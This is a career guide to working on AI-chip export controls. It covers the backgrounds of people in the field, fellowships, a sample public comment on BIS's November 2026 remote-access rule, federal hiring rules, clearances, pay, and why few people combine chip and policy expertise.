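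Export-control lawyers and compliance officers can most easily show that they are relevant, because every employer in the field has to read the rules. BIS needs them to draft rules, congressional committees need them to amend bills, and companies need them to avoid breaking the rules. They are weakest at spotting definitions that read well but describe nothing an engineer would recognise. For example, a lawyer reading the November rule's term "linked data centers" will ask whether facilities have to share resources, balance workloads and copy data, or whether one of the three is enough. An engineer will add that cloud companies routinely copy data between distant sites that could never train a model together.

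Alasdair Phillips-Robins moved quickly from law to chip policy. He clerked for a federal appeals judge, then advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on AI, semiconductors and export controls from 2023 to 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Alasdair Phillips-Robins*. He then became a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, and has since left. He probably learned more about the technology in two years in Raimondo's office, where he could question BIS's engineers, than he would have from any course. Very few lawyers can get that job, but one at a law firm can ask to work with a client's engineers on export classifications.

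Former officials often use the same knowledge to work for several kinds of employer. Maxwell Roberts worked on semiconductor export controls at BIS before becoming a researcher at IAPS. Meghan Biery, a former Marine Corps officer, handled strategic trade at the National Security Council and was a senior adviser at BIS. She then joined the Semiconductor Industry Association (I-Connect007, *Meghan Biery Joins SIA as Director of Global Technology and Security Policy*). Borman became a trade lawyer at the firm Akin while also serving as an outside expert for CSIS.

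These moves show that policy experience at BIS is in demand. They also give employers a reason to ask candidates about their paying clients. Someone who advises chip exporters while writing for a think tank may do both honestly, but the think tank's readers should know about the advisory work.

### China specialists and investigators

Jacob Feldgoise studied public policy at Carnegie Mellon with a minor in Chinese studies, and went to China as a Boren Scholar, through a US government language-study programme. He also worked for the House of Representatives. He is now a senior data research analyst covering AI chip supply chains and export controls, according to CSET's page *Jacob Feldgoise*. The word "data" in his title matters because CSET needs not only people who can read Chinese procurement notices but also someone who can analyse several thousand of them and draw a finding.

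The November rule gives China specialists more to do, because data centres and exporters have to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. A customer may be a Singapore company owned by a Cayman Islands company owned by someone in Shenzhen. Machine translation lets more people read Chinese documents, so a specialist's value increasingly lies in knowing which register to search, what is missing from it and whether a stated owner is plausible.

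IAPS doesn't ask for Chinese in its advertisement, even though two of the topics listed are smuggling to China and China's chip industry. The person reading an application may not see how the language is relevant, so an applicant with good Chinese could make it obvious by including one procurement record they have translated and explained.

IAPS explicitly accepts investigators and journalists, as well as people with experience in intelligence analysis or in oversight of research funding and technology programmes. Its advertisement mentions investigative roles for junior researchers, but only research, policy and technical roles for senior ones. This is probably a mistake, since the general definition of relevant experience covers both levels, but a reporter with ten years' experience would do well to apply for both levels, which IAPS allowed.

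Trevor Jones combined investigation with regional knowledge. According to the Federalist Society, he investigated companies in the Chinese defence industry for a Washington think tank that works on trade controls, and studied industrial policy in Taiwan on a Fulbright scholarship, before going to Harvard Law School. The law degree should give him a sense of what would count as proof, which many investigators lack, but it takes three years. A journalist who wants to move sooner could write one article with a quantitative researcher, who would ask how many cases the reporting had missed.

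### People who came in from further away

Tao Burga has a degree in behavioural decision sciences, with specialisations in national security and data. Burga then worked as a research assistant on human-robot interaction and forecast the social effects of advanced AI at New York University. IFP's *Tao Burga* mentions no background in chips, but Burga became a technology fellow at IFP with export controls as a main subject.

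In between, Burga held a compute policy fellowship at IAPS, during which Burga wrote *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* with researchers from CNAS. On a paper like that, experienced co-authors correct a newcomer's mistakes before anyone else sees them, and the next employer can read the paper and ask the co-authors who did what.

Hamish Low followed much the same path after working as an industry analyst covering telecoms and technology. Low took part in the IAPS fellowship and the summer fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then became a research associate on IAPS's compute team. A colleague on the team with a computer science degree also did both fellowships.

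Most of the successful outsiders described here did supervised work on a narrow question and then published it. People with less access to mentors can at least publish work on a narrow question. It is unclear how much the fellowships themselves helped. They may have picked people who would have succeeded anyway, and think tank websites don't list the fellows who left the field.

### Fellowships

Five programmes come up most often. The lengths below are the usual ones.

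| Programme | Where fellows work | Usual length | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Federal agencies, Congress, think tanks | Up to two years | Engineers and scientists who want to learn government from inside |
| TechCongress | Congressional offices and committees | About a year | Technologists who like fast, varied work |
| RAND technology and security fellowship | RAND research teams | Varies | Researchers with technical depth |
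| IAPS | A supervised project, in Washington or remotely | About three months | Career changers who need a first publication |
| GovAI | A supervised project | About three months | Researchers still testing whether the field suits them |

All five have paid their fellows, but the amount varies by round and often by experience. Applicants planning for 2027 should check whether there is a current call and, if so, rely on it for dates, pay and eligibility.

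Nationality may determine which fellowships a candidate can take. Horizon and TechCongress fellows need the right to work in the United States, and some government placements require citizenship or a security clearance. IAPS accepted remote fellows from many countries in its 2025 round. All fellows spent the first two weeks in Washington in September, where they met an assigned expert and planned a project. Remote fellows also had a budget for conferences and visits.

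For an engineer who already knows chips, Horizon or TechCongress is probably the better use of time, because an engineer can learn export law from a book but needs a year in an office to learn why a committee's staff ignored a good memo. A lawyer or China specialist has more to gain from IAPS or GovAI, where there is time to study the technical side and someone to check the result. People with children or a mortgage may be unable to take a three-month post with no promise of a job afterwards, and part-time writing is more realistic for them.

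### Courses, degrees and committee seats

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI courses, offers a selective course on frontier AI governance that takes six days full time, or longer part time. 80,000 Hours reports that former students have gone on to RAND, CSET, IAPS and GovAI, but it's unclear how much the course helped, since ambitious people take such courses and might have been hired anyway. The course is a quick way for an engineer to learn the policy arguments. It is less useful for a lawyer because it isn't about chips. A lawyer would be better off with an introductory university course in computer architecture and IAPS's free primer on how AI chips are made.

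Few universities teach export controls as a subject. The best-known American option has been the nonproliferation degree at the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, but Middlebury announced in 2025 that it would wind down the institute's residential graduate programmes by 2027. A general master's in public policy, like Egan's, usually takes two years and makes sense for someone who also wants to change country or profession. A mid-career chip designer can learn the same things in a good paid fellowship without giving up two years' salary.

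80,000 Hours recommends that students who are sure they like computer engineering study it and then work at a company such as Nvidia. This is the slowest route, but the only one that produces real hardware experts. 80,000 Hours also warns that industry salaries can make people reluctant to move into policy later.

Senior engineers can also seek a seat on one of BIS's technical advisory committees, which advise on the performance limits in the rules. Members have traditionally served unpaid for up to four years and needed a Secret-level clearance. A seat therefore suits someone whose employer will pay for the time, usually a company whose products are subject to export controls. The engineer learns how officials weigh a threshold, and the company gets an early view of their thinking. An engineer considering a seat should check whether the relevant committee is active and whether the Senate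 bill that would create new committees for chips and AI has passed.

### Writing a comment on the November 2026 rule

Everyone described above can produce a piece of relevant work by submitting a public comment on BIS's remote-access rule. The 60-day comment period ends on 19 January 2027, and commenters don't need a law firm or an affiliation.

A two-page comment has room for one argument. Princeton University researchers (2025) could cover several fields in their response to a government request on AI research priorities because the request was about a national plan. A comment on a rule is more useful if an official can accept or reject it without a meeting.

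The question should come from what the writer knows best. A data-centre engineer could propose a test for whether facilities are "linked". A trade analyst could ask what evidence would justify adding a sixth country to the high-risk list, or removing one. A China specialist could use two real companies to show why the ultimate parent is hard to identify. A hardware-security engineer could propose a way for a data centre to prove that it qualifies for the recommender-system exception.

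The 12-million threshold also has a problem that takes only arithmetic to explain. TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a Chinese customer can use at once, but not how long the customer can use them.

| Customer | H100s rented | TPP | Days | Chip-days | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 750 | 11.9 million | 365 | 273,750 | No |
| B | 7,500 | 118.7 million | 3 | 22,500 | Yes |

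Customer A gets about twelve times as much computing as customer B, but only B's use counts as significant. At 40 percent of peak speed, A could perform roughly 9 × 10²⁴ operations in the year, nearly 30 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

A comment on this would begin by stating who the writer is, any financial interest in the outcome, the section of the regulations (§ 744.24) and the change requested. The table and two or three sentences of explanation would fill the rest of the first page. The writer should read the definitions in full before sending the comment, because one of them may already deal with duration, and complaining about a gap that BIS has already closed would badly weaken the comment.

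The second page would offer wording. BIS could keep the present threshold and add a yearly limit, measured in TPP multiplied by hours of use. A limit of 52.6 billion TPP-hours would equal 6 million TPP running all year, or about 380 H100s. Customer A would exceed that limit twice over. The writer should acknowledge in the comment that 380 is a judgement and give figures for a stricter and a looser limit, so that an official who disagrees about the number can still use the idea.

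The comment then covers the proposal's drawbacks. Cloud companies already meter use for billing, but they would have to add it up over twelve months and across linked sites. Some harmless customers, such as a Chinese retailer running a customer-service model all year, would need a licence. A determined customer could still split the work among unconnected providers. A comment that omits these points reads like lobbying, and an official will think of them anyway.

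Comments go through regulations.gov under BIS-2026-0628 and should cite the rule's identifier, RIN 0694-AK50. BIS asks writers to name the file after themselves or their organisation. It publishes whatever isn't properly marked as confidential, so an engineer should leave out anything learned under a confidentiality agreement and check whether the employer needs to approve the text.

It is uncertain whether officials will act on a public comment. One hopeful precedent is BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued "in response to requests from the public" for clearer checking procedures, though those requests probably came largely from chip companies with lawyers. BIS also attributes the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the officials who read the comments may not be able to change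 the text.

The comment is still worth writing as a work sample. 80,000 Hours thinks a single widely read analysis of a technical policy issue can establish someone as a credible voice. Few people read the comments on a federal rule, so the writer should also send it to the three or four researchers who have published on the same point and ask what is wrong with it. An employer can check the arithmetic in ten minutes. AI models can now draft a respectable comment, so the employer should also ask the applicant to defend the yearly limit aloud, starting with why it isn't half as high.

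## How applications are judged and what the jobs pay

An engineer who writes a good comment on the remote-access rule can show it to a think tank and be judged on the work. BIS first checks whether an applicant's résumé meets a list of minimum requirements. An engineer who would do the job well can fail at that stage because their two-page résumé doesn't show how their six years of work meet those requirements.

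### Direct hire

BIS advertised its 2026 engineering posts under direct-hire authority, which lets a federal agency fill a post without the usual rating and ranking of applicants or preference for military veterans. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, grants this authority where candidates are scarce or the need is critical. According to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*, it covers general engineers across the government from GS-11 to GS-15 until the end of 2028, unless OPM ends it sooner. (GS grades are the levels of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale.)

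An agency using direct-hire authority still has to advertise the post, so a manager can't meet a promising chip designer at a conference and hire them on the spot. The designer has to apply and meet every minimum requirement. Federal employees who lost their jobs in a reorganisation can also claim priority if they are well qualified, and there may be more of them than usual after the job cuts of 2025. New employees normally serve a year's probation.

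How BIS should choose among qualified applicants is less clear. *Direct Hire Authority Under 5 USC § 3304*, a study by the Merit Systems Protection Board, found that OPM wants agencies to hire qualified people in the order they find them, while agencies want to consider quality. BIS interviews or tests its applicants, so quality probably counts there. Applying on the first day does no harm, and it could help if order counts too.

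The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advertised at least five general engineering posts between January and April 2026, and each was open for only seven or eight days. BIS's *General Engineer Job in Washington, DC* (2026), for example, opened on 23 February and closed on 2 March. Applicants therefore need an alert on USAJOBS, the federal jobs website, and a résumé and university transcript ready to send. BIS can use one notice to fill several similar posts, though.

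Some vacancies aren't open to outsiders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Computer Engineer (Cybersecurity) Job in Washington, DC* (2026) advertised a role in advanced computers and networking that would have suited many data-centre engineers, but only "status candidates", who are mostly current and former federal employees, could apply.

### The degree and the year of experience

A general engineer at BIS needs a bachelor's degree from a school with at least one accredited engineering programme, or a degree with calculus and advanced courses in five of seven areas such as thermodynamics, circuits and materials. In a mid-2026 notice for a GS-13/14 engineer, the Department of Commerce also accepts applicants who have learned engineering in other ways and can prove it with one of the following:

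- registration as an engineer in training or a professional engineer's licence
- a pass in the Fundamentals of Engineering examination
- 60 semester hours of science, mathematics and engineering, including the specified courses
- a degree in a related subject, such as physics or computer science, and at least a year of professional engineering work under an engineer's supervision

The last of these is useful in this field because many people who run data centres studied computer science. A year may not be enough, though, because the standard also ordinarily calls for a plan of intensive training or several years of similar experience. Applicants with foreign degrees need a course-by-course evaluation from an accredited private organisation, which is hard to arrange within a week.

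Lawyers, trade analysts and China specialists without the required education can't get the engineering posts, however much they know about chips. They have to look for jobs with other titles.

Applicants also need a year of "specialised experience" at a level equivalent to the next grade down. This experience can come from outside government, and what it must include depends on the grade.

| Grade | What the year of experience has to include |
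|---|---|
| GS-11 | Helping to check products and documents for export-control or other regulatory purposes; a doctorate or three years of study towards one can replace this |
| GS-12 | Evaluating products for the same purposes, coordinating such work and writing it up |
| GS-13 | Analysing policies on a relevant technology and working on varied engineering projects |
| GS-14 | The same kind of policy analysis, and leading complex projects across several fields |
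| GS-15 | Using licence applications and product classifications to judge security risks, and leading such projects |

The first two rows come from one vacancy, which the Bureau of Industry and Security advertised around May 2026 for an engineer specialising in lasers and sensors. Advertisements for chip jobs at those grades might be worded differently. But on this evidence, an engineer from industry who has never handled an export licence has a better chance at GS-13 or GS-14 than at GS-12 or GS-15. A new PhD could try GS-11.

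### Résumés, tests and interviews

Résumés are limited to two pages, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warned applicants for its February GS-13 post that it would ignore anything after the second page. Applicants have to give exact dates for each job, and the weekly hours if these were under 40. Including a photograph, an age or a Social Security number makes an applicant ineligible. The résumé itself has to show the required experience, so applicants should describe what a published report analysed and who used it rather than just link to it.

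For some posts, applicants then take an online assessment called USA Hire, which covers reasoning, judgement and dealing with people as well as engineering. They should allow three hours, though most finish sooner. The government usually reuses the answers for a year for other vacancies that require the same assessment, so a careless attempt for a post an applicant doesn't much want can hurt later applications. For one GS-15 post, the Department of Commerce set a minimum score and rejected anyone below it.

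Other posts have a structured interview, in which interviewers ask systematically what candidates have done in the past or would do in a hypothetical situation. The Bureau of Industry and Security used one for several GS-14 posts covering chips and chipmaking equipment, and assessed technical competence, technical credibility, strategic thinking and planning.

### An etch engineer applies

Suppose an engineer with six years in an American fab applies for the GS-13/14 post. The engineer develops etching steps, which use reactive gases to remove material from a wafer and leave the circuit pattern behind. The table compares the first draft of the engineer's résumé with the job requirements.

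| Requirement | What the first draft contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US citizenship | Citizen since birth | Met |
| Engineering degree | Accredited degree in chemical engineering, with transcript | Met |
| A year at the level of a GS-12 | Three years as a senior engineer | Probably met |
| Using engineering experience to analyse policies on a relevant technology | Nothing | Not met |
| Working with engineers and programme managers on projects that combine technologies | Introduced a new process with the lithography, deposition and measurement teams | Met |
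| Writing technical analyses and explaining them | Monthly reports on defects, presented to managers | Met |
| For GS-14 only: leading complex projects across several fields | Led five etch engineers for 14 months | Doubtful |

The fourth line is the most likely reason for rejection. The engineer's best achievement is "reduced etch defects by 18 percent on a leading logic process", which is impressive but has nothing to do with policy. The person screening résumés may not be an engineer and has no reason to assume that someone who understands etching has also thought about rules for etching equipment.

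The engineer may have done relevant work without thinking of it as policy. For example, compliance staff may have asked the engineer whether an etching machine exceeded a limit on the Commerce Control List before the company sent it to a plant abroad. Or the engineer may have worked out how a proposed restriction on fluorinated gases, which etching uses heavily, would affect production. The notice calls for analysis of "policies associated with commodities or technologies" and doesn't mention export controls at this point, so the environmental work should count too. Work on a company's own rule about wearing gloves in the clean room almost certainly shouldn't count.

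If the first example is true, the résumé could include a line like this:

*March 2024 to present, about 8 hours a week. Compared etching machines and recipes with US export-control limits. Wrote 14 assessments for compliance staff and explained to managers which transfers to an overseas plant needed a licence.*

By July 2026 that would be about 120 weeks at 8 hours, or 960 hours, which equals 24 weeks of full-time work. The post requires 52 weeks of specialised experience. The engineer easily qualifies if the year of work only has to include policy analysis along with the project work and reports, but falls short if policy analysis has to fill the whole year. The Commerce Department doesn't make clear which reading applies, so it is worth asking the contact person named in the notice.

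BIS credits unpaid work in several of its 2026 notices, but by the same arithmetic, a public comment that took 40 hours adds only one week of experience. The comment is good supporting evidence and something to discuss at interview, but it can't replace a year's experience.

An engineer with no such experience shouldn't invent it. Exaggeration can lead to rejection, and a false statement can lead to dismissal, a fine or prison. A better option is to volunteer to help the compliance staff and apply again a year later.

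The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also improve the wording of its job notices. An earlier GS-14 notice, probably from 2025, asked for a senior technical expert and named lithography, etching and doping as examples. It also asked for experience advising on the technical parts of guidelines or policies, but an etch engineer could at least tell that BIS wanted etch engineers. A hiring manager who wants people from fabs could add one or two examples of policy analysis that someone in a fab might have done.

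The post also calls for a technical expert in two or more areas from a long list. This requirement is listed under the duties, and the minimum experience needs to relate to only one area, so a specialist probably wouldn't fail the first check because of it, but it could still decide the interview. The etch engineer can truthfully claim semiconductors and advanced manufacturing. Adding artificial intelligence because a machine-learning program helped to find defects would invite questions the engineer can't answer.

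Reaching GS-14 would take better evidence of leadership. Running a team of etch engineers isn't cross-disciplinary, but introducing the new process might be, if the engineer coordinated the other teams rather than just attending their meetings. A person hired at GS-13 can normally be promoted to GS-14 in this post without competing again.

Finally, the engineer should prepare for an interview about more than engineering. The Commerce Department lists thirteen qualities it will assess for this post, including attention to detail, negotiation, integrity and stress tolerance, but not technical knowledge. Interviewers are likely to ask what the engineer would do if a Defense Department reviewer wanted to refuse a licence for a technical reason the engineer thought was wrong. The engineer should also be ready for an online assessment, which the application instructions mention, although the description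 of the selection process mentions only the interview.

### Clearance, drug tests and shares

All these BIS engineering posts require US citizenship and a top-secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", which is mostly intelligence that needs extra protection. Investigators may look at an applicant's credit, finances, criminal record and drug use. They also ask about foreign relatives and contacts, which many people in the chip industry have. These ties don't automatically rule anyone out but can slow the investigation.

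The investigation follows a tentative job offer and can take many months. For the GS-15 post, it has to be finished before the new employee starts. Resigning from a fab because of a tentative offer is therefore risky. Drug testing is also required before employment and continues at random afterwards, and a state law that permits cannabis doesn't change the federal rules. BIS won't pay for the move to Washington.

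New engineers also fill in OGE Form 450, a confidential report on their investments, debts and outside positions. Ethics officials use it to look for conflicts of interest. Under section 208 of the federal criminal code, officials may not take part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. A licence application from a company whose shares they own is a clear example, and a rule aimed at a small group of companies can be another.

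Suppose the etch engineer owns $40,000 of shares in a company that makes etching machines. The ethics rules have long exempted small holdings of listed shares, up to $15,000 for a case involving a named company and $25,000 for a rule that affects a whole industry. The engineer is over both limits. (Diversified funds are usually exempt, so an ordinary index fund shouldn't be a problem.)

Selling the shares is usually more practical than keeping them and staying out of the company's cases. So few companies make advanced etching machines that staying out of one company's cases would rule out much of the work BIS wanted an etch engineer for. If the engineer has to sell to avoid a conflict of interest, the government can issue a certificate that postpones tax on the gain, provided the money goes into approved investments. The engineer has to get the certificate before selling, so it makes sense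 to speak to the ethics office first.

For a year after leaving a company, an official should generally stay out of cases in which it is a party, even if they have sold their shares in it. An ethics official can permit exceptions. A manager hiring someone from a big equipment maker should find out how many of the division's cases that person would have to stay out of.

### The think-tank route

IAPS assessed applicants for its 2025 research posts in four stages: written application questions, a written task, an interview and reference checks. It aimed to finish each stage within two weeks, so the process should have taken about two months. It asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the questions, and sometimes added a short test or interview of up to an hour before the written task. Applicants could not send a cover letter, and staff involved in hiring refused requests to meet.

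IAPS required no particular degree. It required at least one year of relevant experience for a researcher and at least five for a senior researcher, and technical work counted. The etch engineer's six years would therefore have met the experience requirement for the senior post, even with no experience in policy analysis.

The written task would have been harder. IAPS doesn't publish it, but says it wants researchers to quantify their answers and represent uncertainty honestly. A sensible way to practise is to spend three hours on a question such as how many chips a Malaysian importer probably received last year, and then write one page for an official that gives a range and the most important assumption. An engineer used to writing for other engineers will probably find writing the page harder than making the estimate.

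Work tests like this are fairer to people who can do the job but have never held a similar one, because the employer sees a sample of their work. They also take up applicants' time. IAPS holds its interview after the task, so it can ask candidates to defend what they wrote.

### The senior intelligence post

ODNI requires more of applicants for Director of the Advanced Compute Campaign. They must show six executive qualifications, such as leading people and driving efficiency, in a two-page résumé, and ODNI disqualifies anyone who sends a longer one. Applicants must also pass a polygraph interview and medical and psychological examinations, which the BIS engineering notices don't list.

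There are four essays of up to 200 words each, on the applicant's commitment to the Constitution, ideas for making government more efficient, work ethic, and how the applicant would help advance the President's executive orders and policy priorities. Applicants have to certify that they used their own words, with no help from a consultant or AI.

The essay on the President's priorities may make some experts uncomfortable, particularly those who want to serve under either party. Applicants must name one or two orders or initiatives and explain how to carry them out. A technical candidate could choose one on chips or data centres and write mostly about implementation. The job may not suit someone who can't find any they would willingly implement. Newly hired directors serve a year's probation within a two-year trial period.

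### Posted pay

Federal pay depends on grade, location and "step", a level within the grade. The federal engineering figures below come from OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*, which covers the Washington area. The government also recruits lawyers and investigators through notices such as the Department of Commerce's *General Attorney (Public Notice Flyer)* (2026) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CRIMINAL INVESTIGATOR Job in Washington, DC* (2026).

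| Post | Posted annual pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GS-11, Washington | $85,447 to $111,087 | January 2026 |
| GS-12, Washington | $102,415 to $133,142 | January 2026 |
| GS-13, Washington | $121,785 to $158,322 | January 2026 |
| GS-14, Washington | $143,913 to $187,093 | January 2026 |
| GS-15, Washington | $169,279 to $197,200 | January 2026 |
| Commerce Department lawyer, export-control enforcement | $85,447 to $197,200 | March 2026 |
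| BIS investigator, export control officers division (GS-14) | $143,913 to $187,093 | April 2026 |
| IAPS researcher | $60,000 to $110,000 | Summer 2025 |
| IAPS senior researcher | $111,000 to $220,000 | Summer 2025 |

New federal employees normally start at step 1, the bottom of the pay range, and take 18 years of ordinary progress to reach step 10, the top. Agencies can offer a higher step to someone with unusually good qualifications, but the candidate needs to settle this before starting. The etch engineer would earn $22,128 a year more at GS-14 step 1 than at GS-13 step 1, so the line about leadership is worth some effort.

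BIS's February notice for a GS-13 engineer listed a maximum salary of $197,200, nearly $39,000 above the top of that grade in OPM's pay table. The figure may be a mistake, and an applicant shouldn't count on it. The same amount is a legal cap on pay that GS-15 employees reach at step 6, so later steps bring no increase.

Federal pay may not rise in January 2027. My Federal Retirement, a website for government employees, projected in mid-2026 that the ordinary pay tables would stay the same, with a proposed increase of 3.8 percent for some law-enforcement staff. OPM had not yet issued the official 2027 tables.

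IAPS set salaries by experience and location, with higher pay in Washington, San Francisco and London. It allowed remote work and part-time work of at least 20 hours a week, with pay reduced to match. Its senior salary range went above the federal cap, but a researcher at the top of the junior range would have earned less than a new GS-13 at BIS.

A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026 would let BIS pay some specialists more. The agency could hire up to 25 technical experts from outside the competitive civil service, at rates comparable to those of senior-level federal employees, for five years. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act* (2026), puts the average cost at about $390,000 per expert a year. That includes benefits and operating expenses, so the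 salary itself would be lower. The bill might also help people like the etch engineer if BIS used the freedom to write simpler requirements.

### What non-US citizens can apply for

Only US citizens can apply for the BIS engineering posts or the ODNI post. Permanent residents have to become citizens first, usually after five years of residence. Dual citizens can apply, though investigators will ask about the other country.

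Think tanks are much more open to non-citizens. IAPS could hire in most countries, and in some cases it could sponsor a visa for the United States or Britain. It asked candidates whose decision to apply depended on sponsorship to check first. Other American think tanks can employ permanent residents without sponsoring them, but some of RAND's government work involves classified material and requires a clearance.

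Non-citizens with permission to work in the United States can also take compliance jobs at chip companies. But US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States, as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt, but an employer may need an export licence before an engineer on a work visa can see the designs they were hired to classify.

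## Why few people know both chips and policy

The hiring rules at BIS can screen out engineers who would do the job well, so the government may be causing some of the difficulty in finding people who know both chips and policy. There is little evidence about how large the shortage is. 80,000 Hours, which exists partly to persuade people to take such jobs, says technical governance has far more open roles than qualified people, but it gives no figures.

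### Is there a shortage?

In mid-2023, an 80,000 Hours guide estimated that about 10 to 20 people were working full time on compute governance, plus 3 to 12 forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware. Erich Grunewald, who wrote the guide while working at IAPS, asked some people in the field, added up everyone he knew of and allowed for some he had missed. He counted only people trying to reduce existential risk, which roughly means the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse, so he would have excluded a BIS engineer who worked on chip licences out of concern about China's military.

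The guide still gives the 2023 estimate, though the field has clearly grown. The eight people on IAPS's compute policy page would make up 40 to 80 percent of that estimate. The rough total of 160 to 490 American posts can't replace the estimate, because many people in those posts know only chips or only policy.

Researchers told Grunewald in 2023 that hardware expertise was badly needed. They were less sure how many more experts the field could use, or whether it would still need them in five years. Some hardware subjects had no expert among people working on existential risk, so a single specialist could add a lot, and hiring more generalists wouldn't fill the gap.

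BIS advertised a series of engineering vacancies under direct-hire authority in early 2026, but this tells us little about the supply of chip engineers because the authority covers general engineers across the whole government. Using direct hire also doesn't prove that few people apply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, used it to recruit a senior adviser on chip research. NIST planned to close that notice on 8 January 2024 or after 200 applications, whichever came first, which suggests it expected more than a handful of applicants.

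Vacancy rates are just as hard to interpret. About 9 percent of BIS's funded positions were empty at the end of fiscal 2024. In the chip industry, about 5 percent of engineering positions were unfilled in 2022, according to *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, a CSET study (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026). The office that ran the government's chip subsidies had 24 percent of its planned positions empty in January 2024, but this was because it was growing, and it had beaten its hiring goal a few months earlier.

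Former officials disagree about whether BIS mainly needs more people. At a House hearing in May 2023, Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, wanted Congress to at least double the agency's resources. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, thought the licensing staff needed to change its culture, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears*. Both could be right, but neither argument is evidence that qualified people don't exist.

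The chip industry's own shortage of workers is better documented. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review calls it significant, especially in hardware design and manufacturing. Karsten and Koslosky cite an estimate that chip manufacturers were short of 13,000 workers in 2022, including 7,000 engineers. So policy employers compete with chip companies for the same people.

A national shortage of engineers makes recruiting harder, but it can't explain why so few of the existing ones work on policy, because policy employers need very few of them. Even if people from the chip industry filled all 490 posts at the top of the estimate, that would be only about one in 400 to 700 of its American workers, based on workforce figures of 200,000 from BIS and 345,000 from the industry's trade association.

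A shortage of people who know both chips and policy is therefore likely, but it hasn't been measured. BIS could provide much better evidence by publishing how many qualified people apply for each engineering post and how often it has to advertise a post again.

### Pay

Chip companies generally pay experienced engineers more than the government or a think tank does. 80,000 Hours says the pay gap between technical industry jobs and governance jobs widens with seniority. OPM agrees that the gap is smallest early in a career, so it aimed its Tech Force recruiting programme at early-career engineers first.

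The gap between semiconductor and federal pay has probably grown. Advertised salaries for American semiconductor jobs rose by more than 35 percent between August 2022 and January 2025, according to NIST's *Building U.S. Semiconductor Workforce* (2025), while ordinary federal pay rises came to about 12 percent. Some of the industry's increase may have come from advertising more senior jobs, so individual engineers' pay may have risen by less.

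Salary figures also leave out shares, which can matter more than salary to a senior engineer. Suppose a chip designer earns a $200,000 salary and received shares worth $400,000 that vest, or become the designer's property, evenly over four years. The designer is considering a GS-14 post in Washington that pays $143,913, the bottom of the range.

| Share price since the grant | Industry pay per year | Pay cut at GS-14 |
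|---|---|---|
| Halved | $250,000 | $106,087 (42%) |
| Unchanged | $300,000 | $156,087 (52%) |
| Doubled | $400,000 | $256,087 (64%) |

Comparing salaries alone can mislead. In this invented example, the designer would lose only $56,087 in salary, but designers who resign usually also forfeit their unvested shares. The best time to recruit them is therefore after the share price falls or at the end of a grant.

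Pay can't be the whole explanation. Big law firms also pay far more than the government, yet Washington has plenty of lawyers who have worked on export controls for both. Wolf and Nikakhtar, for example, were working for law firms by the 2023 hearing. A few years at BIS make a trade lawyer more valuable to clients, but it is much less clear that they make an etch engineer more valuable to Intel.

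### Citizenship

Karsten and Koslosky report that six in ten people who earned advanced degrees in semiconductor-related engineering and computer science in the United States in 2024 were international students. These graduates cannot hold jobs that require a security clearance unless they become citizens.

That figure covers new graduates with advanced degrees. CSET estimated in 2022 that only 22 percent of engineers and software developers already working in the American chip industry were non-citizens. The citizenship requirement therefore rules out about a fifth of the engineers BIS might recruit from industry, but a far larger share of recent PhDs.

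The delay can also be long. A graduate in a technical field can work for up to three years on a student visa, then for up to six on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Employers have to win a lottery for one of 85,000 H-1B places a year, and new H-1Bs now carry a $100,000 fee. Someone who graduates at 25 and gets permanent residence only at the end of those nine years would be 34, and would usually wait another five years for citizenship. People from India and China can wait decades for permanent residence alone.

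Citizenship requirements are a good explanation for a shortage at BIS, but not at think tanks, many of which can hire non-citizens. If these requirements were the main cause, think tanks should employ many foreign chip engineers who couldn't join the government. IAPS's compute team doesn't fit that pattern, although one small team is weak evidence.

### Specialisation, secrecy and distance

Chip expertise is spread across many jobs that have little in common. Karsten and Koslosky found 3,441 postings for manufacturing jobs at American chipmakers between January 2023 and April 2025, spanning 85 occupations. Chip companies told BIS in a 2023 survey that an engineer new to the industry typically needs one to two years of extra training. A lawyer who reads about chips in the evenings, without an engineering background or access to a factory's equipment, won't reach the same level.

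The same study found that electronics-manufacturing skills appeared 562 times as often in these postings as in American job postings generally. Karsten and Koslosky had selected the postings partly by searching for words such as "etching" and "photolithography", which inflates the figure, so the training time is better evidence.

Specialisation mostly explains why policy people don't become hardware experts, but not why hardware experts don't learn policy. Specialisation among engineers also means BIS can have ten of them and still lack the right one for a lithography case.

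Trade secrecy probably makes it harder for chip engineers to move into policy. Think tank researchers build their reputations by publishing, but a process engineer's best work may stay confidential for years, leaving little to show an employer who wants a writing sample. Engineers can always write about public material, though, and there don't seem to be any figures on how many engineers this problem deters.

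Distance is another plausible but weak explanation. Chip manufacturing jobs are concentrated on the West Coast and in the Southwest and Northeast, with other large employers in places such as Idaho. Karsten and Koslosky note that engineers with four-year degrees look for work over a wider area than technicians do, so many would presumably move for the right job. A subtler problem is that people learn from neighbours and former colleagues, and an engineer in Phoenix who can easily meet someone from a rival fab may never meet a licensing officer.

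### A new field without a ladder

Few people have had time to gain long experience of both chips and policy, because the broad controls on AI chips date from October 2022. Someone who started working on them that month has had just over four years to learn, and an engineer who left industry a year later and then did a one-year fellowship has had about two years in a policy job. BIS controlled chips before 2022, but far fewer employers wanted people who could connect a data-centre processor's speed with export law.

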